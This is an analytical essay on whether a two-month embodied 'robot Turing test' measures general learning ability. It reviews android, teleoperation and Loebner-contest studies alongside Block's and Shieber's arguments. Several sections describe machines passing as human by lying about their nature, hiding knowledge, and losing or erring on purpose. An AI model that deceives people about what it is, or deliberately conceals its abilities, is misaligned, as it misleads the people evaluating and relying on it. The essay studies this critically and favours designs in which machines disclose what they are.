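A more realistic hand did worse than these ratings might suggest. Stock-Homburg and colleagues used an android modelled on a human, with soft silicone skin and heated palms. Fifteen blindfolded people touched its outstretched hand twice and a person's hand twice, in random order and without a handshake. Eleven identified the first hand correctly, and all fifteen identified the last. If they had been guessing, at least eleven would have been right about 6% of the time, so the first result is weak evidence,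 but all fifteen would have been right only once in 32,768 experiments. A judge who spent two months with an android would touch it far more often than these participants did.

### Movement without a body

Software can also remove a robot's appearance from a video while keeping its movement. In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of people and humanoid robots into plain moving figures with no metal, clothes or faces. They made 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of robots. Real robots appeared in 257 of the robot clips, mostly at public shows and competitions, and the rest were simulated. Thirty people rated every clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human). The researchers dropped five raters whose scores were inconsistent with the others'.

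| Action | People | Real robots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 1.21 |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.26 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.53 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 3.23 |

Robots did worst at fast movements that need balance, but people also rated them well below humans for simply standing. Walking was among the robots' better actions, which fits IRON's success on stage. The simulated robots, which replayed recorded human movements, scored higher than the real ones, so part of the problem may be the motors and joints.

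Real people averaged only 3.92 for walking, so a robot would have to match that score, not a 5, to pass as human. But these average ratings don't show how often a viewer would have mistaken a robot for a person. The conversion software, designed for human bodies, may also have smoothed away some of the robots' jerks or added errors of its own.

For the robot test, this method could remove gait from a recording. But a judge who lives with the robot sees it directly, so for the method to work, the judge would have to watch everything through a headset for two months.

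### The same robot with different drivers

With identical robots, the body stays the same and only the controller varies. The experiment would go like this:

1. The experimenter randomly gives half the robots a human operator and half an AI. All have the same body, synthetic voice, cameras and delay in responding.
2. Every judge learns that the driver may be a human or an AI, with equal chances.
3. Each judge spends the same amount of time with one robot and may set it any task its body can manage.
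4. The judge says whether a human or an AI was driving.
5. The experimenter compares how often judges said "human" about the two kinds of driver.

The result should depend on the last step, which compares how often judges say "human" when an AI drives the robot with how often they say it when a human does. Comparing the AI-driven robot with a person in the flesh would mostly measure the difference between their bodies, and a 50% threshold would not account for how judges rate the robot when a human is driving.

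This design also prevents meals and colds from revealing which robot is driven by a human. Neither robot eats, and the synthetic voice sounds the same when the operator has a cold.

What judges believe beforehand affects their verdicts, so researchers have to tell them all the same thing. *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (2011) shows how much that information can vary. Participants watched an on-screen character that sometimes looked where they looked, and judged whether a person or a computer was moving its eyes. A computer controlled the eyes every time, but the researchers described the supposed person to some participants as cooperative, to others as competitive, and to others as knowing nothing about the task.

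Minato, Sakai and colleagues (2022), in *A study of interactive robot architecture*, used a similar deception with ERICA, an android that looks very human and could keep up a first conversation for about ten minutes. They told 25 people that ERICA sometimes ran by itself and sometimes had a remote operator, then had each person talk to it. ERICA always ran by itself, but 12 of the 25 felt to some degree that somebody was operating it. Those who thought it was running by itself mentioned conversations that broke down over whose turn it was to speak, and badly timed murmurs of agreement.

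It's impossible to say how good 12 out of 25 is without a human-operated ERICA for comparison. The program would have matched a human if people had also suspected an operator in 12 of 25 conversations that really had one, but it would have been far behind if they had suspected one in 24. Minato and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is missing, and say that making an android behave like a human by remote control is difficult. ERICA also chose what to say from 80 prepared scripts on 25 topics, so even a favourable comparison would not have shown general ability.

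### Pressing buttons with iCub

*Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) made a cleaner comparison using iCub, the Italian Institute of Technology's humanoid robot. It tested people in pairs. Each person sat beside an iCub and played a reaction-time game, pressing buttons in response to signals. Either the other member of the pair controlled the iCub's button presses from another room, or a program did. The program's reaction times stayed within the human range, but their distribution had a different shape from a person's.

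Participants recognised the human driver more often than chance would predict, yet the program still passed. Both results are possible if passing means that participants did no better than guessing when the program was driving. Suppose they judged 60% of the human-driven robots and 50% of the program-driven ones to be human-driven. The program would pass despite the 10-point gap. The institute (IIT) said the result showed that people cannot tell which of the two they are dealing with. That claim is too strong, because participants recognised the human more often than they would have by guessing.

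The game is also very narrow, because only the timing of a button press could distinguish the drivers. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes earlier experiments in which Wykowska and colleagues used this approach with pointing and gaze. The robot started to move either after a fixed delay or at a moment set by a person's key press. Experiments like these are good for finding out which cues people notice, but a program could pass one without being able to do anything else.

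Raters can also judge what is driving a robot by watching it talk to somebody else. In *Towards Objective Evaluation of Socially-Situated Conversational Robots* (2023), outside raters watched 924 one-minute extracts from 69 conversations and decided whether a human or an autonomous system was speaking through the robot. They tended to answer "human" more often for the human-driven robots. This method makes it easy to collect many verdicts on the same behaviour, but the raters can't ask the robot anything.

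### A robot concierge in Barcelona

*AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) reports the closest experiment to the full design, which took place in a robotics laboratory in Barcelona. Either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini controlled a two-armed robot called IVO. Thirty-four people asked IVO about a fictional university building and decided whether to hand it a package. The person and the model both wrote their replies as text, which IVO spoke in the same voice. IVO's movements also came from the same software in both cases, and the person or model only decided when to trigger them. The experiment therefore compared conversation and simple decisions, and couldn't have revealed a difference in manual skill.

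Participants knew that the driver would be either an AI or a human. Each had four interactions with the same kind of driver, lasting two to four minutes on average, and after each one said which they thought it was. They were right in 71 of 136 cases (52%). Hriscu and colleagues conclude that people couldn't reliably tell the drivers apart.

The separate figures for each driver look rather different:

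| Driver | Judged human | Judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 18 of 68 (26%) | 50 of 68 (74%) |
| AI | 15 of 68 (22%) | 53 of 68 (78%) |

Participants said "AI" about three quarters of the time, whether the driver was a human or an AI. The gap between the two was only 4 points, but mainly because the human drivers were so often judged to be AI. The estimate of the gap is also imprecise. Even if all 136 verdicts were independent, which they weren't because each person gave four, the 95% interval would run from about −10 to 19 points.

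The humans probably scored low for several reasons. Like the AI, they had to keep to the facts in a document, and their language was even more formal than the AI's. They also had to type. To match them, the researchers delayed the AI's replies by one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 50-character reply took about 16 seconds. Participants cited slow replies as a reason for their verdict 90 times, and 70 of those verdicts were "AI". Participants were even more likely to be wrong about a human driver when they felt confident.

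### When the body makes people look like machines

The Barcelona results illustrate the main weakness of putting both candidates in the same robot. If the body is clumsy or the link is slow, the human seems robotic too, and the machine passes without having improved.

Suppose that in a clear channel, such as a good video call, judges say "human" about 80% of people and 30% of a certain machine. The gap is 50 points, so the machine fails easily. Now put both in a robot. In a share q of the interactions, the robot's faults hide everything about the driver, and judges say "human" only 20% of the time. In the rest, they judge as well as before. Then

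gap in the robot = (1 − q) × gap in the clear channel.

| Share of interactions that the body spoils | Human driver judged human | Machine judged human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 90% | 26% | 21% | 5 points |

With a margin of 10 points, the same machine fails in the first two rows and passes in the last. In the last row, even a machine that judges never took for human in the clear channel would pass, since its gap would shrink from 80 points to 8. The figures in that row are close to those from Barcelona. This doesn't prove that IVO's body caused the Barcelona results, since the operators' instructions could have had the same effect.

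A link that adds just 0.3 seconds of delay could make a normal human response feel wrong. In handshake experiments that Prasad and colleagues describe, people preferred a robot that responded to an offered hand after 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and liked a delay of 0.6 seconds less.

Some researchers have deliberately degraded the human's performance. Nisky and colleagues tested handshakes through a stylus that could push back against the participant's hand. Participants could almost always tell a person's handshake from a pure algorithm's. Two other versions of the test make the difference less obvious, one by adding noise to the human's movements and the other by combining the forces from the human and the algorithm. Karniel and colleagues had proposed the combined version earlier.

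This makes sense for ranking algorithms that would all fail a direct comparison with a human. Avraham and colleagues used the noisy version to compare three algorithms. One that replayed the participant's own earlier movement did about as well as one that used machine learning, and both did much better than a model of human muscles. But matching a noisy human doesn't show that any of them matched a human.

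### How good the human operator has to be

Before testing an AI, the experimenter should have human operators and a deliberately crude program control the same robot, and compare how often judges call each human, much as Jones and Bergen used ELIZA. If h is the share of human-driven robots that judges call human and c is the share for the crude program, then h − c measures how well judges can still tell the two apart when both act through the robot's body.

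h − c has to be larger than the margin, or the crude program would pass too. With a margin of 10 points, a sensible minimum for h − c would be 40 points. A machine that came within 10 points of the human operators would then have covered at least 30 of those 40 points, or three quarters of the distance between the crude program and a person. This is a reasonable requirement, because the gap between ELIZA and real people was 45 points in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test. The Barcelona experiment had no crude program, but h was only 26%, so with a 10-point margin, any program that people judged human at least 16% of the time would have passed.

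keepamovin's rule is different, because the robot has to convince its judge and nobody compares it with a human driver. A poor body then causes the opposite error. If only 26% of human drivers convinced their judges, a machine exactly as good as a human would fail about three times in four. For keepamovin's test, the operators should therefore convince most of their judges as well as beating the crude program by 40 points.

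If the human operators fall short, the experimenter can shorten the delay, let them speak instead of typing, or give them several weeks to practise. Without practice, an operator who is new to the controls might drop a cup they would never drop with their own hands. The AI may have an advantage because it can read the sensors in the robot's joints directly, while the operator watches a camera picture. Judges could then learn to associate clumsiness with human operators, and identify the AI because it pours tea without spilling any.

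The test can also cover only skills that operators can perform through the robot. If a good violinist can't play a scale through it, the AI's failure to play one isn't evidence that the AI can't learn the violin. The experimenter should have operators try each kind of task first and exclude any they can't do.

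## General ability and imitation of humans: whether either shows the other

Even with a good robot body and well-trained human operators, it isn't clear what passing or failing the robot test would show about a machine's ability to learn. Two arguments link the test to the learning definition. According to the acting argument, a machine that can learn any human skill could learn to pass, and according to the new-skills argument, any machine that passes must be able to learn any human skill. If both arguments were right, the same machines would count as AGIs under both Hacker News proposals.

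### The acting argument

Neither commenter spells this argument out, but it would go like this:

1. People can learn to pass as a kind of person they are not. Undercover police officers do it for months.
2. Passing as a human is a skill of the same kind.
3. A machine that meets UltraSane's definition could learn any skill a human can.
4. So it could learn to pass as a human.

The second premise is the doubtful one. An officer who poses as a drug dealer changes their clothes, vocabulary and life story, but still gets hungry and remembers being a child. People never have to learn to pass as human, because they are human. Strictly speaking, it isn't a skill that humans learn, so UltraSane's definition doesn't require a machine to learn it.

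A good learner can also be bad at imitating something very different from itself. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, quotes Turing's remark that a man pretending to be a machine would do very poorly, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. This comparison slightly understates the machine's chances, because the man lacks an ability he needs, while a machine with every human ability would mostly have to learn when to perform below its ability.

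A defender of the argument could break the performance into parts. The machine has to invent a childhood and keep the details straight, tease a friend without hurting them, and cook a passable dinner. Novelists, actors and cooks learn to do these things, so each part is on UltraSane's list. Doing them all at once for two months is harder, but undercover agents do something close to it. This makes the conclusion plausible, but not proven, for a machine with enough experience of people.

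### Would dry leaves make a good hiding place?

The cognitive scientist Robert French thinks that no machine could get that experience without living a human life. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, proposes "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people have built up without noticing. For example, the judge asks the candidate to rate, from 1 to 10:

- "Flugly" as the name of a glamorous Hollywood actress, and then as the name of a child's teddy bear
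- dry leaves as hiding places
- banana peels as musical instruments
- the smell of a hospital corridor

Most people think Flugly is a terrible name for a film star but a good one for a teddy bear, perhaps because it sounds like "fluffy" and "cuddly". They don't get this from any rule or dictionary. French's judge first asks a large random sample of people a long list of such questions and records how their answers are distributed. She then asks both candidates the same questions and decides that the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's is the human.

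With enough questions, this method would detect very small differences. To simplify, suppose each question has two possible answers and a typical person gives the majority answer 80% of the time. If the machine gives it 70% of the time, about 100 questions are enough for the person to give it more often than the machine in 95% of tests. If the machine reaches 78%, the judge needs about 2,200 questions, which is 37 a day for two months.

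But a machine could pass under French's rule by working out the most popular answer to every question and always giving it. It would match the majority better than any real person does, so the judge would call it the human. She should look instead for a candidate who disagrees with the majority about as often as people usually do.

Other questions are about the body. French asks candidates to press their palms together, fold down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, then try to separate the other fingertips one pair at a time. People can't separate their ring fingers. He also asks whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold soup or like a foot waking up after being asleep, and reports that everyone he has asked chose the foot.

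These questions would be a problem even if a human and an AI operated identical robots. The human can try the finger exercise in the control room, while the AI has to rely on knowing how human hands work. The judge can therefore still learn about the operator's body by asking, even though it is hidden.

French thought it absurd that programmers could put in all the answers, especially when the questions contain made-up words. But a language model can learn many of these associations from what people have written about smells, toys and film stars. French's claim that this could never be enough is now fairly easy to test. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations doesn't refute it, because most of the judges made small talk, whereas French's judge would bring a prepared list of questions.

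Even if French is right, failing his questions doesn't show that a machine is a poor learner. People get these associations from years in a human body, so a machine without those years has not had the same inputs. French says that intelligent people from other cultures, or with disabilities, would fail too, and that failing shows nothing about intelligence. He compares the Turing test to certifying people as strong only if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Anyone who did it would be strong, but nobody will, so the test is useless for finding strong people.

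### A machine that won't pretend

A machine might also be able to pass the test but refuse to try. Block distinguishes a *disposition* to behave in some way from a *capacity* to do so. A system has the disposition if it behaves that way when given a certain input, and the capacity if it would do so given that input and the right internal state, such as wanting to. Someone who pretends to be stupid has the capacity to answer sensibly but not the disposition.

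UltraSane's definition is about what a machine "could learn", while the robot test measures only what the machine does. A machine that tells the judge it is a machine fails the test, however much it can learn.

Refusal is a bigger problem with a robot than in a text chat. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a program posing as someone's aunt in a chat window could produce what the aunt would type without representing that it is lying. A robot that lives among people would notice that its arms are unusually heavy and that it never gets thirsty. To pass as human, it would have to lie deliberately, perhaps even by pretending to use the bathroom.

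The experimenter can make refusal less likely by telling the judge about the possible deception, as in the design with identical robots, where every judge knows that the driver may be an AI. Misleading someone who has agreed to this is more like bluffing at poker than deceiving a friend, so an honest machine might be willing to do it. If it still refused, the experimenter would learn nothing about its abilities.

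### The new-skills argument

The argument in the other direction depends on the length of the test:

1. Over two months, a judge can ask the candidate to learn all sorts of things, such as a card game, a dance step or a few phrases of Dutch.
2. The machine's makers can't prepare it for all of them, because they don't know what the judge will ask.
3. A human companion would learn these things, so a machine that didn't would give itself away.
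4. So a machine that passes must be able to learn whatever a judge might ask of it.
5. So it could learn any human skill.

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, uses a similar idea to rank any two AI systems, A and B. B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or A pretending to be B, then guesses which it is. If B is right no more than half the time, plus a small margin, A ranks at least as high as B. Mitropolsky reasons that A can then do everything B can, at least as far as B can tell.

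That qualification matters because B can only notice the lack of an ability that it thinks of testing. Also, if two systems each have a skill that the other lacks, each may fail to imitate the other, and then neither ranks above the other. This conflicts with Mitropolsky's claim that any two systems can be compared. He was still running the experiments when he published the idea in March 2026.

### Excuses

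The third premise of the new-skills argument is too strong, because people often don't learn what someone offers to teach them. They may say they have no patience for cards, or try the dance step once and give up. Block notes that most people in a long Turing test would get bored and let their attention wander, and that some would complain about it in nearly every remark. A machine can behave the same way.

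A machine that refused every offer to teach it a skill would look suspicious. If a typical person accepts half of such offers from a friend, the chance that they would refuse ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. But a machine that learned five of the ten skills would look normal, and it could choose the five that its makers had prepared it for. The test therefore requires it to learn only about as much as a typical person would, which is far less than "any skill".

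The machine's makers can lower the requirement further by choosing a suitable character for it to imitate. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, calls this trick "PARRY's finesse", after a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, since a paranoid person might well ignore a question or change the subject. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing a model of an autistic patient that could run on a typewriter with no computer attached, because it never responded.

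keepamovin says that the machine must play human but doesn't say which human. The experimenter should therefore choose the character, for instance a curious adult who likes trying new things, and give human candidates the same instruction.

### Sixty skills out of thousands

A judge who taught one new skill a day would get through about 60. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, gives a formula for what such a sample can show. The judge draws k tasks at random from all possible ones, and the machine succeeds if it does more than three quarters of them. If the machine can really do less than half of all possible tasks, the chance that it will succeed anyway is below

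e^(−k/16).

The formula gives 2.4% for 60 tasks, about 1 in 140 million for 300, and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber's own figure for 300 tasks is 1 in 10 billion, which doesn't match the formula.

Shieber was writing about conversations, but the reasoning also works for skills. Learning sixty randomly chosen skills would be decent evidence that the machine can learn more than half of all skills of that size, but it would not show that the machine can learn every skill. A judge at home also doesn't choose skills at random, so the judge will test the machine on many card games and recipes, but not on welding or anything that takes years to learn.

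The judge also can't tell how much data the machine needed. A robot that learns a card game in one evening may have played ten million similar games beforehand. It could then meet the definition if "the same inputs" means only the same lessons, but fail under stricter readings.

How much a pass proves also depends on what the machine was built to do. *The flawed Turing test* describes a hypothetical AI built to track rats across a city. If it unexpectedly passed a Turing test, that would be strong evidence of intelligence, but a pass by a machine built for the test would be much weaker evidence.

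Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a machine is a general learner, and that general learners pass the robot test 60% of the time. If other machines pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that this machine is a general learner to 40%. If the other machines' makers have trained them for the test and they pass 40% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only 14%.

### Aunt Bertha's conversations

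Block described a machine that would pass a conversational test with no ability to learn at all. It works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite because an hour's typing is limited and so is the number of words.
2. They keep only the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
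3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from it.
4. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with everything the two have typed so far, and continues in the same way.

The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever joke, one of the programmers thought of that joke. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who didn't know the trick would think the man was a genius.

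This machine makes the second premise of the new-skills argument false in principle. If the judge explained the rules of a card game after ten minutes and started playing after forty, the machine would make the right moves, because its list would include that conversation, along with every other set of rules the judge might have made up. The machine would appear to have learned the game, but only its place in the list would have changed. Block thinks a robot could work the same way, because its senses have limited precision, so only a finite number of things can happen to it in a given time.

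McDermott isn't convinced that the machine is as stupid as a toaster. Someone could take a program that really thinks, work out in advance what it would say in every possible conversation, and store the results in a table. He argues that we can't rule out that the table would be as intelligent as the original program, though it would stop working sooner. That limit is enough to disqualify it under the learning definition, because a table that covers two months can't learn anything in the third.

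Block also mentions a version of the table that stores just one reply to each remark. McDermott observes that this version can fool judges only if they don't compare notes, because two judges who typed exactly the same things would get exactly the same answers.

### How big the table would be

Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He estimated that an hour's test allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, and a single imaginable counterexample refutes a claim about what a word means. But someone who treats the robot test as evidence is concerned with machines that could actually be built.

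Shieber worked out how long a conversation such a table could cover. At one bit of information per letter, as before, a word carries about five bits. At 200 words a minute, talk carries

5 × 200 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7 bits a second.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so t seconds of talk allow 2^(16.7t) of them.

| Length of talk | Information in bits | Possible conversations |
|---|---|---|
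| 10 seconds | 167 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 40 seconds | 667 | 10²⁰¹ |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 | 10¹⁵⁰⁵ |
| 1 hour | 60,000 | 10¹⁸⁰⁶² |
| 120 hours | 7.2 million | 1 followed by about 2.2 million zeros |

Shieber takes from physics an upper limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits on what the universe can store, and raises it to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous. A table of that size would run out after about 670 bits, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. With the original limit, it would run out after 24 seconds.

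McDermott got a similar result with a different count. He assumed the judge would use up to 85 words a turn, mostly from a list of 10,000 common ones, which gives more than 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. With 50 turns in an hour, the table would need around 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries.

A bigger store hardly helps, because doubling its size adds only one bit, or 0.06 seconds of conversation. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated that a universe ten times as old would add 0.6 seconds. He also allowed for the time a signal needs to cross the store and return, which would be billions of years if the store filled the universe. This cut the longest possible test from 37 seconds to 27. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would run out after 5.6 seconds of conversation.

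### Small programs with narrow abilities

Shieber's calculation rules out a complete table, but an imitator doesn't need one. Block suggested combining a small table with some tricks, like those Weizenbaum used in ELIZA, to imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person. MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human* (2006) describes a program that worked a little like this, Rollo Carpenter's winner of that year's Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate people. It drew on a database of its own past conversations with people online.

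McDermott objects that nobody has shown how a few tricks could shrink the table enough. One obvious trick, storing the judge's name in a labelled slot so that the same replies work for every judge, barely reduces its 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries. He thinks anyone who shrank the table to a practical size would have had to solve serious research problems about knowledge and language.

Language models are certainly too small to converse by looking up replies in a table of complete conversations. A model that takes up one terabyte contains 8 × 10¹² bits, and a table of that size would run out after 43 bits of conversation, or about nine words. A model that keeps up a sensible conversation for fifteen minutes must therefore be doing something else.

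A system that passes as human could still be specialised. A company could train a model on millions of hours of domestic life until it learned patterns for chatting over breakfast, playing common card games and avoiding unfamiliar tasks. The model would be compact and would reply sensibly to things nobody had said before, but it might be unable to learn to solder a joint, however long someone taught it.

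Shieber would answer that a random sample from *all* possible conversations would expose such a model. This is probably true, but real judges choose from a much narrower range, and the company can study what they tend to choose. His argument shows that the machine has to generalise, but not that it generalises far enough to learn any skill, so a judge still has to test it on skills its makers were unlikely to expect.

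### Playing human

keepamovin wants even a superhuman machine to play human. Such a machine would have to answer slowly, hide much of what it knows and make some mistakes.

The first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, shows that a program can pass as human with little intelligence. Ten judges from the general public typed to six programs and two people, for about seven minutes each. Each conversation had to stay on one topic, and the rules forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges took it for a human. It relied mostly on repeating the judge's own sentences with the pronouns changed. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so answers that made no sense seemed to fit.

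The program also made typing mistakes on purpose. *Turing test (UNCLASSIFIED)*, a message on a linguistics mailing list, quotes an account of it typing wrong letters and going back to correct them while the judges watched each keystroke. Later contests controlled typing speeds so that fast typing wouldn't give programs away, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*. The 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island, which gave it an excuse for not knowing many things.

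Cynthia Clay, one of the humans, talked about Shakespeare, and three judges classified her as a computer. At least one of them did so because they thought no human could know so much about him.

Persona prompts have a similar effect on current models. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human much more often when it was told to play an introverted young person. The prompt changed the impression the model made without teaching it any new skills, so differences in scores can reflect the choice of character as well as ability.

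Random typing errors would not be enough to make a machine pass as human for two months. McDermott gives the example of asking Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 ÷ 203. She should take longer over the division, so a machine that waited five seconds before every answer would look odd. To pass, the machine needs to know which problems people find difficult, what mistakes they make, and how they improve with practice. This understanding of people would be useful to a teacher, but it is one ability among thousands, and a machine without it would fail the robot test even if it had all the others.

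Pretending to be human also hides the learning ability that the definition is about. If the robot understands a new card game after one hand, it has to keep losing for the rest of the evening so that it doesn't seem too quick. The judge then can't tell it from a machine that really does learn slowly. The pretence may spare the judge a distraction, but it also removes some of the best evidence the judge could have had.

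### Four kinds of machine

General ability and passing can come apart in both directions:

| | Passes the robot test | Fails the robot test |
|---|---|---|
| **Can learn any human skill** | A machine that has studied people closely and agrees to play one | A machine that could do the same, but tells the judge on the first evening what it is |
| **Can't learn any human skill** | A machine trained on domestic life, playing someone who prefers familiar hobbies | Weintraub's whimsical program in a robot body |

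The machine that admits what it is would refute the claim that every general learner passes, and the domestic imitator would refute the converse, that whatever passes is a general learner. Neither is known to exist, but the first requires only general learning and honesty. The domestic imitator is harder to build, because it has to pass whatever tests a judge thinks of for two months, and each thing the judge teaches it makes it less likely to pass. A long test with an inventive judge therefore gives some protection against false passes, but a general learner that refuses to lie would still fail a longer one.

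### Repairing the test

One fix is to judge a machine's work instead of its likeness to a human, as Ng's Turing-AGI Test does. The machine can then disclose that it is a machine and work at full speed, and it doesn't have to answer questions such as how Coca-Cola feels. Block warns against asking judges whether a candidate is as intelligent as an average person, because they may mark down a capable machine for a machine-like style of thinking. Judging results against a stated standard, such as whether a repaired pipe leaks, avoids this problem. But if the makers can predict the jobs, they can train a specialised machine for them. The test also leaves out much of what comes up between people who live together, such as noticing that someone is upset.

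Another approach keeps the robot test but has a panel set aside verdicts based on differences that don't matter to ability, such as missed meals. The panel would need a rule for deciding which differences matter. An obvious one is whether the difference would stop the machine from learning some human skill, but that rule relies on the learning definition. Some cases would still be difficult. Companies pay people to name products, so a machine with no feeling for names lacks a human skill, even though rating "Flugly" as a name looks irrelevant to ability.

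The experimenter could also test learning separately from the robot test. Other people would invent the skills, and the experimenter would choose among them at random and test the machine before the lessons, after them, and again some weeks later. The machine would not have to hide its speed in these tests, and its makers would have to declare what it had trained on.

| Repair | Honest machine | Very fast machine | Domestic imitator |
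|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the work | Can pass | Can pass | Fails if the jobs are unexpected |
| Count only relevant differences | Can pass if the panel ignores its admission | Can pass | May still pass |
| Add a test of learning | Passes only the learning part | Passes the learning part openly, but must hide its speed in the other | Probably fails the learning part |

Of these repairs, only adding a test of learning measures the ability that UltraSane's definition describes. With that test in place, requiring the machine to pretend to be human does little except fail machines that admit what they are. A better design would keep the robot and the two months but tell the judge from the start that the companion is a machine. The judge would teach it some of the randomly chosen skills at home and record what it learned, how many lessons it took and what it could still do at the end. Human volunteers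 would take the same lessons for comparison.
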